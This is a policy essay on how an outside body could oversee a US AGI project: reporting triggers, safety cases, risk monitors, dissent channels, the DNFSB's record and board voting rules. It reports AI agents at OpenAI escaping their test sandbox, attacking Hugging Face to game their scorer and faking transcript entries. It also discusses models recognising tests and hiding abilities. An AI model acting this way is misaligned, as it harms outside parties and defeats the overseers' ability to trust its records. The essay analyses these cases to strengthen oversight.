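On 18 August 2026 OpenAI offered $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products to "democratic government oversight bodies". OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) argues that small teams using paper-era methods can't review systems that work at machine speed. The company also plans to test tools that would let reviewers examine the records of a decision made with AI, including what the system received, what it produced and which other software it used.

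OpenAI says it does not and should not oversee the government. Participating institutions would keep control of their evidence and findings, and the tools would work with other companies' models "where feasible". These are sensible limits, and many overseers could use the training. But the offer is for government bodies, so a private watchdog would apparently not qualify. OpenAI has not said how much of the $5 million is credits, which cost the company less than their face value and cannot be used to pay staff.

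OpenAI has a conflict of interest because it also sells AI to the Defense Department. An overseer who relies on OpenAI's training and tools might have to decide whether one of the company's models gave a commander bad information. This could cause trouble even if no one at OpenAI interfered. Staff who have learned one company's products tend to keep using them, and when the credits run out, the oversight body must find the money to continue or start again with another supplier.

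A company's model may also be biased when it reviews that company's work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models tended to score their own summaries above others that people judged equally good. The study tested summaries, not military decisions, and its models are now old, but an overseer would still be unwise to use a company's model as the only reviewer of that company's work. The overseer could accept the company's training and buy its main tools elsewhere. Companies could also pay into a common fund controlled by Congress, so that none of them chose who received its money.

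### What contacts can do

An organisation with no formal power can still matter if the right people trust it. One benefit is early warning, because people who know a field well notice signs of a hidden project, such as colleagues leaving for jobs they won't describe, even without access to secrets. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

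Contacts also matter in a crisis, because officials have little time to find experts and call the ones they already know. An adviser who has been useful on small questions is more likely to be heard on a large one. Having a plan ready helps even more. In November 1991 a Harvard team had just finished a study, funded by the Carnegie Corporation, of how to secure Soviet nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union broke up. Within weeks, Congress passed a law to pay for securing them. For an AGI project, the equivalent might be a draft order to suspend training that lists who must receive it and what they should check before work resumes.

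Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, doubts that advice is enough. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall 2025), he also wants early warning and prepared plans, but he told technologists that the government needs them "not in advisory roles, but in positions of authority". He is right that a trusted adviser can still lose the argument, but a technologist who takes a senior post in the Defense Department is no longer an outsider. Informal influence can also disappear quickly, because an official who trusted the overseer may leave, and the successor has no obligation to listen to it.

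### Whether officials would listen

The best recent evidence on officials' views is a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published in September 2026. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed responses between April and July. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and nearly half of that group had served in the Defense Department.

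In written answers, many respondents complained that the government lacks the expertise to check companies' claims and cannot independently test AI systems, a gap that an outside overseer would fill. Some warned that the government's dependence on companies lets them shape policy for profit. Others said that no framework exists for acting on a warning that humans are losing control of an AI. One thought that removing oversight by military lawyers and inspectors general could be "deeply catastrophic".

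Testing was the most popular of the listed ways to prevent an AI catastrophe. The report puts the share who rated it effective at 74% in the detailed results and 79% in a summary. Of the respondents, 38% wanted speed and safety weighed equally, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. These views are more cautious than the department's official strategy suggests.

The sample limits how far these numbers generalize. The researchers recruited through their own networks and respondents' suggestions, and paid each participant $150. They acknowledge that people who already worry about AI may have been more likely to take part. Of the participants, 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence without proof of safety, supported the study. The think tank says its supporters don't determine its conclusions,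 but a hostile official would mention the connection.

A respondent who supports more testing may also be unwilling to obey a particular tester, and could prefer that the department do the testing itself. In their foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the think tank's head, Philip Reiner, describe a gap between what these experts believe and what their institutions do. An outside overseer would probably find sympathetic people inside the project but should not assume that they could change its course.

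### Capture and its remedies

Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests of the body it oversees. It seldom requires a bribe, because the overseer's staff learn about the system from the project's engineers, come to see problems as the engineers do, and may hope to work with them one day. The risk is high in AI because few people understand the largest models, and most of those people work for the companies that make the models.

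People already move between the military and its suppliers, a pattern known as the revolving door. GAO found that 14 large defence contractors employed 1,718 former Defense Department officials in 2019. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in 2024, a few months after he stepped down as head of the NSA. In 2025 the Army made four technology executives, one of them from OpenAI, part-time lieutenant colonels. These moves don't prove improper influence, and the Army may well get good advice. But an overseer that hired from the same circle would often judge the work of former colleagues or future employers.

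Research on revolving doors is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined firms defending clients against it had, on average, been tougher in their cases, perhaps to show their skill.

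Banning oversight staff from working for the project or its suppliers for some years after they leave would address the temptation, as with the patent examiners, to favor possible future employers. But a long ban could drive away the few people worth hiring. A shorter ban seems better, with pay good enough that staff don't need to leave. Staff should also disclose their past employers and shares, and stay out of decisions that affect either.

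The evidence for cutting the financial tie is stronger. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of who pays. Measuring smoke against a fixed limit is also much simpler than judging an AGI. Even so, an AGI overseer could copy most of the design by getting its money from outside the project, using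 examiners whom the project's managers do not choose, and having a second team repeat some of the tests.

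## How an overseer would find out that a system is dangerous

The engineers who train and test an AI system will probably be the first to notice that it is dangerous. An outside overseer will learn of the danger only if the engineers report it, their managers pass the report on, and someone who receives it understands what it means. Hastings-Woodhouse has designed such a reporting system for a centralised US project. Most of the people in it would work inside the project, under a civilian-led board, but Congress could give an outside body the right to receive the same reports.

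### What sets off a report

Her three triggers for a report are fixed dates, growth in training compute and the appearance of a listed capability. Each can miss cases that the others may catch. A quarterly report can miss a training run that starts and ends between two dates. A compute threshold would catch that run, but it would miss an old model that becomes more capable when someone connects it to better tools. The list of capabilities would catch the old model, but only if somebody tests it again.

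Writing the list is the hardest part. Hastings-Woodhouse looked at AI companies' safety frameworks in 2025 and found most of their thresholds vague. xAI, for example, named the tests it would use but not the scores at which it would act. Many existing tests also measured skills far below the level that could cause a catastrophe. She therefore wants the project to develop "limit evals", expensive tests of whether a model could do something disastrous from start to finish. Until they exist, she would set the threshold for reporting especially low. This is sensible, though people who receive many reports may stop reading them closely.

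Events at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that the list also needs to cover behaviour. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board. Their staff repaired the affected service and resumed the tests, and agents broke into Hugging Face within a week. On 20 July, about seven weeks after the team noticed the first signs, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

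None of Hastings-Woodhouse's triggers would clearly have caught this in May. Leaving a note for another agent isn't an impressive capability, and it needn't coincide with a reporting date or a jump in compute. An overseer should probably ask for another trigger that applies whenever a system breaks a rule its operators set, even if no harm results.

Automated monitoring can help, but only if it is running. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not using them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, it had used lessons from the incident to improve the monitor for its review, so the version it had in July may have done worse.

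### Urgent warnings

For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse would copy the Critical Information Communications system (CRITIC), which has carried urgent intelligence warnings to the president and other senior officials since 1959. A declassified CIA report she cites found that the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one in the system's first year. Little is public about how CRITIC works today. According to the most detailed public description, from 1979, any government official could write a message but only the NSA could send it, using equipment that delivered it to every recipient at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let contractors write messages, and would hold drills like the State Department's, which aim to deliver a test message in under ten minutes.

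Simultaneous delivery would help an outside overseer because no manager could hold back a warning while deciding whether it was embarrassing. But her version sends warnings to the president and teams within the project, so a law would have to add the overseer. The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, so in a military project the department would control the channel for warnings about its own work unless the overseer automatically received a copy.

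She would also let any technician, however junior, halt a training run. The technician would call a designated colleague, who would stop the run without anyone else's approval. This colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The technician might then have an hour to justify the halt, and halting the run for longer would require approval from more senior people. Similarly, anyone on a Toyota production line can stop the line.

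A saboteur could misuse this power. Hastings-Woodhouse offers a weaker version in which staff may only request a pause, but that works only if the danger develops slowly enough for someone to review the request. Under a rule OpenAI has since adopted, staff should pause an activity that triggers the most severe kind of monitoring alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An overseer could learn a lot from a log of such pauses, especially if it recorded who ended each one and why.

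### Staff who disagree with their managers

Many concerns are not emergencies. An engineer might think that the tests are too easy, or that her managers have hidden a fault by training the model to stop displaying it. Several agencies have dissent channels for such disagreements. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of an objection from those that try to resolve it. She wants the project to have the second kind, which agencies tend to use for technical disputes.

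Hastings-Woodhouse models her proposal on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors. An NRC employee who believes that colleagues have overlooked a safety problem can submit a "differing professional opinion". Three people review it, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal their decision. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the AGI project's internal auditors sit on the project's review panels. She would also let a surrogate argue the case so that the dissenter could stay anonymous, because fear of retaliation has often kept people from using existing channels.

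Anonymity would be hard to preserve in a small, secret project. If only four people have seen a test result, a surrogate does little to hide which of them is worried about it. The auditors would also be judging their own employer's work. An outside overseer could reduce that conflict of interest by appointing one of the three panel members and receiving every decision.

An engineer who uses the project's dissent channel may have no legal protection if her manager demotes her for it. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' complaints, has called it "untested" whether existing statutes cover people who use such channels. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has urged Congress to add dissent channels to the Whistleblower Protection Act. Hastings-Woodhouse would make the same change to the separate law for defence contractors, which might employ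 many of the project's engineers.

Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* describes broader protections. They cover independent contractors, unpaid advisers and interns, and let them give trade secrets to oversight bodies but not to the public. An AGI overseer would need similar rules, because a private company may own much of the evidence.

### Safety cases

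Reports and complaints help an overseer only when somebody has noticed a problem. In a safety case, the developer must give a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

Suppose a developer claims that its model will not copy itself out of the laboratory while staff use it for research. The developer might argue that the model lacks the necessary skills, or that the laboratory's controls would stop it if it tried. Each argument depends on further claims, for example that the testers gave the model a fair chance to show its skills, or that the model cannot reach the system that records its actions. The developer has to support every claim with evidence, and a reviewer can challenge whichever looks weakest.

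Hastings-Woodhouse would require a safety case before the first and largest stage of training, after that stage, before staff start using the model, and whenever the model is about to gain access to new systems, data or computing power. The project could proceed only if the board accepted the case. Each case would include a plan for emergencies. She compares this with the NRC's rules, under which a reactor's designer must show that a large core meltdown is likely to happen less than once in 10,000 years.

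She concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much stronger than today's. She thinks the project should keep to the standard anyway, and accepts that this will probably mean pausing. Her position is consistent but hard to hold if officials believe that China is a few months behind. They might be tempted to keep the requirement formally but accept weaker arguments. An overseer could make that harder by recording, before the project submits each safety case, what evidence the case would have to contain.

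### Auditors and risk monitors

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that two separate teams do the checking. The auditors would check whether staff follow the safety rules and whether the rules work. She points to a team at Anthropic that tries to show how the company's own safety techniques could fail. The Defense Department's inspector general and GAO could do some of the auditing, but she doubts either has enough technical expertise. One of her suggestions is a special inspector general for the project, like the one Congress created to examine spending on Afghanistan's reconstruction.

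At each checkpoint, the risk monitors would estimate the probability of every serious outcome that could follow from continuing to the next checkpoint, including loss of control. They would also forecast the risk several steps ahead, but they would take no part in deciding whether it was worth taking.

This separation comes from a debate about regulating dangerous chemicals. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, warned that mixing the estimate of a risk with the decision about what to do can distort the estimate. For example, an official who wants a project to continue has a reason to prefer a risk estimate of 1% to one of 10%. But the council did not recommend separate staffs, because people in separate offices talk to each other less. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes of AGI justify separate staffs anyway, and suggests that the two teams meet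 weekly.

Her separation would be stronger if the risk monitors worked for the outside overseer. While they remain project employees, their careers depend on the leaders who want to proceed, even if somebody else makes the decision. The auditors have a better reason to stay inside the project, since they need to watch the daily work.

### Why the estimates are so weak

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that no established method can produce the probabilities she wants the risk monitors to provide, and that experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown partly by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup generators, many of which they have measured, but nobody has comparable figures for the parts of an AI model.

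The monitors could instead count failures in tests. If a model completes *n* independent test runs without doing anything forbidden, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 runs, they would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. That many runs is feasible, but a model that fails once in 10,000 runs would still fail about 100 times in a million uses. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but testers can't safely give a model a real chance to seize control of something important.

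Models can also recognise tests. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that some can tell when people are testing them, and that a model may deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities or conceal its aims. Suppose that a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. If it recognises a share *q* of the tests, then

observed failure rate = (1 − *q*) × real failure rate.

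If the model recognises 99% of the tests, 30,000 clean runs show only that its real failure rate is below about one in 100, rather than the one in 10,000 the monitors would have inferred. If it recognises every test, the clean runs reveal nothing about how it will behave in real use. The monitors are unlikely to know what share of the tests it recognises.

An overseer should take a failed test more seriously than a passed one. Records of the model's behavior in ordinary work can help, as can tests that closely imitate that work, but a capable model may recognize that it is being tested.

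Hastings-Woodhouse hopes that the monitors' estimates will improve as they gather evidence, and that AI systems will help them forecast. Even crude estimates would have some use, because a sharp rise between checkpoints or a large disagreement between two teams would need explaining. They are much less suitable for a rule such as "stop if the risk exceeds 1%", because the methods are so weak that whoever chose the monitors could largely determine whether the project stopped.

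### The outside investigation at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident led to the closest thing yet to a real test of outside oversight. On 26 August, OpenAI released its account along with METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from another safety organisation, Redwood Research, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days.

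The investigators had planned to stay for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, the records of what individual agents did and wrote, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. On the third visit OpenAI gave them 1,196, some of which were also in the first set. They discovered only then that a term they had taken for a phase of the agents' work was the name of an agent. If they had stopped on the original schedule, their findings would have included that mistake and probably others.

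OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later break-in at OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled questions that METR had previously proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added one about whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. They also agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread, and whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. An overseer deciding whether to let the work resume would need answers to all three.

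The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access that METR considers necessary for a thorough investigation. The table compares that access with what the investigators had at OpenAI.

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, but not the research model that accounted for about 95% |
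| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, covering slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| The ability to search training data for similar incidents | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not run the main model either, because it had locked the model away after the incident.

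Even with these limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Some continued even after noting in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

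Some agents also looked for ways to alter their transcripts, wrongly believing that the scoring program would read them for signs of cheating. The investigators found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small, obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out having missed subtler changes. An overseer who relies on a system's records should therefore insist that the project keep a copy of them where the system can't reach it.

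The three investigators could not have read all this material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, including a chart that left out a large amount of data, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Another company's model would have been safer, although sending it the transcripts might have raised secrecy problems.

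OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. It also limited quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty, though the private version had over a hundred. In return, METR could describe the main terms of the arrangement and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation. METR says OpenAI had not. METR had a similar arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for an earlier study, published in May. METR says the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in that study but had no editorial control.

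METR took no payment for the August investigation, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its staff say they also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An overseer with a legal right of entry would have much less reason to worry about invitations.

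In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the online forum LessWrong, a reader accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when investigating plane crashes, required by law if necessary. METR, however, praised OpenAI for sharing data and answering questions, and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

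Both views are reasonable. Only five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role, the public had learned far more than it would have from the company alone. But OpenAI could have refused to cooperate, and it had a strong reason to agree because Hugging Face had already made the attack public. A classified project that had harmed nobody outside it would have no such reason. The investigators also arrived after the attack, so their success is weak evidence that outsiders could have spotted the danger beforehand.

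### The Defense Department's own assessors

The Defense Department's nearest equivalent to Hastings-Woodhouse's auditors is a team that Congress ordered in Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act. The text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). The department had to set up the team by 1 June 2026 under its chief AI officer, with members from the armed services, the military commands and other parts of the department. By June 2027 the team must write a standard framework for assessing AI models, including how to test them and what records developers must keep. The team expires at the end of 2030, when another part of the department takes over its work.

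Even an outside overseer could use this framework, by asking for the tests and records it requires. But the statute also requires the team to enable "rapid development or procurement" of AI models, so its members have to promote the technology they assess. The statute sets no minimum standard for models. Basumallik and colleagues also criticise its undefined terms, such as "governance structures", which make it difficult for Congress to judge whether the team is succeeding.

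They also worry about the exemption for research systems and systems with few users, because some of the department's most powerful models may be both. The schedule is another problem. In June, Trump ordered the department to revise its buying procedures within 120 days so that it could adopt the most advanced models quickly. That made the new procedures due about eight months before the assessment framework.

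No public statement appears to confirm that the team exists. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the office that must lead the team had filled only three of ten posts in its division for the responsible use of AI by February. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. By April, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI, and the council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

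The office has also moved further from the top of the department. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, the office's head used to report to the deputy secretary, but since August 2025 has come under the undersecretary for research and engineering. That undersecretary would quite likely run an AGI project. GAO also notes that the department's January strategy redefined "responsible AI" to include using models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military operations. In a speech reported by the War Department, Hegseth told the office to measure how quickly the military deploys AI, and named "test and evaluation" among the barriers he was "blowing up".

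Congress can at least find out whether the team is running. Section 1533 requires the department to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of setting up the team, so if the department set it up by the deadline, the committees should have been briefed by 1 July.

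## Advice, mandatory reply and veto: the powers a board could hold

An overseer that finds a danger in an AGI project needs some way to make the project's leaders act. The weakest legal power is to recommend a change, and the strongest is to forbid a step. Between them are the power to demand a reply and the power to impose a delay.

| Power | What the overseer can do | What the project can still do |
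|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Advise the leaders to change or stop something | Ignore the advice without explanation |
| Mandatory reply | Make the leaders accept or reject the advice in writing, with reasons | Reject it, or accept it and then do little |
| Delay | Suspend a step for a fixed time | Continue when the time runs out, or sooner if the law allows an override |
| Permission | Approve or forbid a step | Appeal, ask Congress to change the law, or break it |

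A duty to reply matters because an official has to sign the reply, and will have to answer for rejecting a warning that turns out to be right. In a classified project, the reply might go only to a few members of Congress, which would make a rejection much less embarrassing. The law could reduce this problem by requiring the project to publish how many recommendations it has rejected.

American contract law has a good example of the power to delay. When a losing bidder challenges a federal contract before the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency must usually suspend the contract for up to 100 days while GAO considers the case. Officials can override the suspension if they explain in writing why the matter is too urgent to wait. GAO can only recommend a remedy, but agencies nearly always comply. An AGI overseer with a similar power could give Congress time to hold a closed hearing,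 or testers time to repeat a worrying test. The power would be less useful against a danger that nobody knows how to fix, because the project's leaders could wait for the delay to end and then continue.

### A board that can demand an answer

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which Hastings-Woodhouse treats as a model for an AGI board, can demand a reply. Congress created it in 1988 to watch over the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. According to the DNFSB, the president appoints its five members "from civilian life" with the Senate's consent. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same political party.

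The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can't set rules for the sites it oversees or fine anyone. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020), the Energy Secretary must accept or reject each of its recommendations, in whole or in part, publish the decision with reasons, and send it to Congress. If the Secretary accepts a recommendation, he must also write a plan for carrying it out. The board can also issue legally binding orders requiring the Secretary to report on a safety matter. In 2020 it oversaw more than 150 facilities with about 90 staff, ten stationed permanently at five of the sites. Congress excluded the Navy's reactor programme from the board's oversight.

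For three decades the department never rejected a recommendation outright. It first did so in September 2019, according to *In Troubling Move, DOE for First Time Rejects Safety Board Recommendation* (2019), a statement by SRS Watch, which monitors the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Workers there handle tritium, a radioactive gas used in nuclear weapons. The board had warned that an accident could expose a significant number of people to enough radiation to cause acute sickness or death, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2020). Its suggestions included keeping less tritium in one place, according to the trade outlet Exchange Monitor. The department replied that its existing measures were adequate, and later rejected the recommendation a second time.

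The board then used its other power and, in October 2023, ordered the department to report every year on safety improvements at the tritium facilities. The board never received the report due in April 2026.

Accepting a recommendation doesn't guarantee prompt action either. In February 2020 the board recommended changes to the department's nuclear safety rules. The department accepted part of the recommendation that June, the board reaffirmed a revised version a year later, and the Secretary gave his final decision in November 2021, according to a notice from the Department of Energy (2021). In mid-2026 the department still hadn't delivered some of the work it had promised the board in the resulting plan.

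### Two disputes over access

In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which told its staff how to deal with the board. According to Exchange Monitor, the order barred inspectors from some facilities, prevented the board's recommendations from covering the department's own workers, and required employees to get direction from headquarters before speaking to the board. The department's leaders said the old manual had blurred the line between the department, which regulates its own sites, and an outside adviser. They also believed the law let them exclude facilities that could not endanger the public, and they denied trying to block access, Exchange Monitor reported at the time. GAO nevertheless found that the order restricted access in ways the statute did not.

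Congress sided with the board in December 2019, adding the sites' workers to its remit and clarifying when the Secretary could refuse access. The Secretary may refuse anyone who lacks the right clearance or doesn't need the access for their duties. Within a year, GAO warned that the department might interpret the second exception too broadly, and recommended that the two agencies agree in writing on what it meant. They signed an agreement in February 2022.

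The agreement worked for a while. In July 2025, DNFSB (2025) told Congress that it had no refusals to report for the previous six months. A year later, DNFSB (2026) listed eight explicit refusals in six months and called its problems with access "the most significant in its history". Some of the refusals followed a memorandum of 10 March 2026, in which two senior department officials asserted that the Secretary can deny access when he decides that a matter is outside the board's jurisdiction. In an April letter to the Secretary, DNFSB (2026) objected that the statute entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board itself considers necessary.

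Several refusals concerned the kind of material that an AGI overseer would need. The department had granted two projects at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble nuclear weapons, permanent exemptions from basic safety rules. When the board asked for the expert reviews behind the exemptions, officials replied that the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes". At the Nevada test site, the board lost access to databases and to the schedule of hazardous experiments. It also had to abandon a review of electrical testers at Pantex, because the department paused its cooperation while its lawyers considered whether the board had the authority to conduct it. A stray current from a tester can be extremely dangerous near a nuclear explosive.

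In the meantime, the department revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four on 13 August, according to a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) requesting an investigation by the department's inspector general. A month earlier, the board had complained that it could not see large numbers of draft safety directives. Neugeboren (2026) was still reporting on the restrictions in Nevada on 23 November, in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*.

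### A board of one

The board is also short of members. It needs three for a quorum, the minimum for a formal decision. Joyce Connery's retirement in January 2025 left it with two, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Thomas Summers left that October, and Patricia Lee has been the only member since. Her term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). Members could once stay on until a successor arrived, but the act that strengthened the board's access in 2019 also ended this in most cases, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*.

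DNFSB can no longer issue formal recommendations because it has gone a year without a quorum, according to a Spokesman-Review article that relied on GAO. The one-year mark passed in January 2026. The law still requires the Secretary to reply to the board's recommendations, but there are no new ones. Exchange Monitor reported that staff can still inspect the sites and order reports because Summers delegated that authority to senior officials before he left. Some department officials have cited the missing quorum as a reason not to respond, but DNFSB says the duty to cooperate doesn't depend on a quorum.

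Filling the seats would not solve all of the board's problems. GAO notes that earlier assessments attributed a decline in its effectiveness largely to bad relations among its members.

This record is mixed evidence for the mandatory reply. The department took the board's formal advice seriously for about 30 years, and when it stopped cooperating, the board could document each refusal for Congress. But the board cannot penalise a Secretary who misses a deadline, and work at the sites continues while it waits. Delays therefore hinder the board and almost never the department. If the law required the board's permission, a project that withheld its test results would delay its own work.

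### A board that can say no

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an act of Congress that would let a board permit or forbid certain steps in a centralised AGI project. Civilians would lead the board, and its members would be technical experts able to judge a safety case. The act would also give them the same access to data centres, information and staff as the contractors who work on site. She wants the experts to be full members whose decisions bind the project, unlike the physicists who advised the Interim Committee on the atomic bomb in 1945.

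Finding such experts would be harder than in nuclear safety, where people broadly agree on what expertise is. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against judging candidates by their publications in machine learning. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had never heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She would choose people who have studied those risks, for example at METR or Redwood Research, and people who have tested military technology. A sceptic could object that the first group consists largely of people who were already worried, since the same survey found that experts who knew the ideas tended to be more concerned. Including the second group would partly answer this objection.

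The board would vote at the four checkpoints where the project must submit a safety case: before and after the main stage of training, before staff use the model, and before the model gains new access. The project could continue only if a supermajority accepted the case. The board could approve one internal use of a model and refuse another. A simple majority would be enough for easily reversed decisions, such as adopting a new test. The project could run small experiments without a vote, on the expectation that the greatest dangers will come from the largest models.

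The board would also make the final decision on emergency pauses. If a technician halted a training run and the auditors and risk monitors found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior official of the executive branch within hours, and the board would decide whether to extend the pause or resume training. The president could also order an immediate halt. Since the data centre would have no connection to outside networks, the president's order would go through the same designated colleague who carries out a technician's request.

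Resuming a paused run would need a supermajority. On a five-member board that required four votes, two members could keep the run stopped. Some people will find it alarming that two unelected experts could hold up a project that a president considers vital. Without the supermajority rule, however, a run that frightened its own engineers could restart while two of five experts thought it unsafe.

The closest existing parallel is probably the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five commissioners make binding rules for civilian reactors. Its staff of nearly 3,000 does most of the daily work, including most of the licensing. The AGI board would have far fewer decisions and could make the main ones itself, but it would still need its own staff to check the project's evidence.

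### What a supermajority protects against

Suppose that the board has five members, and that each wrongly approves an unsafe system 30% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least four approve the same unsafe system is

5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 3.1%.

If three votes were enough, the chance would be 16.3%. The extra vote makes a large difference, but only because the members' mistakes are independent. If all five think alike, they are wrong together 30% of the time and the voting rule makes no difference.

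| | Three votes needed | Four votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe system passes, independent mistakes | 16.3% | 3.1% |
| Unsafe system passes, members think alike in half of all cases | 23.2% | 16.5% |
| Unsafe system passes, members always think alike | 30% | 30% |
| Safe system blocked, independent mistakes | 16.3% | 47.2% |

In the last row, each member also wrongly rejects a safe system 30% of the time. Under the four-vote rule, the board would then block nearly half of the safe systems it reviewed. Its members might accept this for an AGI, since a project can resubmit a safe system with better evidence but may be unable to undo the release of an unsafe one. But the project's leaders would constantly face wrongful rejections and would have good reason to complain to Congress.

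The five members' judgments would be hard to keep independent, because all five would probably read the same safety case and test results. A model that hid its abilities during testing would mislead them all. Appointing people from different professions would help a little, but it would help more to give some members evidence from a second team of testers and to have every member record a view before the board discusses the case.

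A limit on party membership matters more under a four-vote rule. If no party may hold more than three seats, the largest party can form a bare majority alone but needs a member from outside the party for a fourth vote. Vacancies also matter more, because with two seats empty the board can't reach four votes and the project can't pass any checkpoint.

An empty seat on the nuclear board, by contrast, weakens the overseer while the department's work goes on. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rule, a president who wanted an AGI would have a strong reason to fill the seats quickly, but also a reason to choose people who would vote yes. The law would have to require four votes rather than four-fifths of the members in office, because otherwise a president could leave four seats empty and need to persuade only one person.

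### Safety and strategy

Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety as far as possible. It could stop a model but would have no say in how to negotiate with China afterwards. She wants this limit partly because a board that controlled both the technology and its use would itself be dangerously powerful.

She admits in a footnote that the two subjects can't be clearly separated. If board members believe a rival is close behind, they may tolerate more risk without noticing. Some uses also raise both kinds of question. Suppose officials want to use a model to forecast international crises. The board could test how often the model invents facts, but it would be much less qualified to judge whether a forecast of war might make war more likely, or how a rival would react to learning that the United States had such a model.

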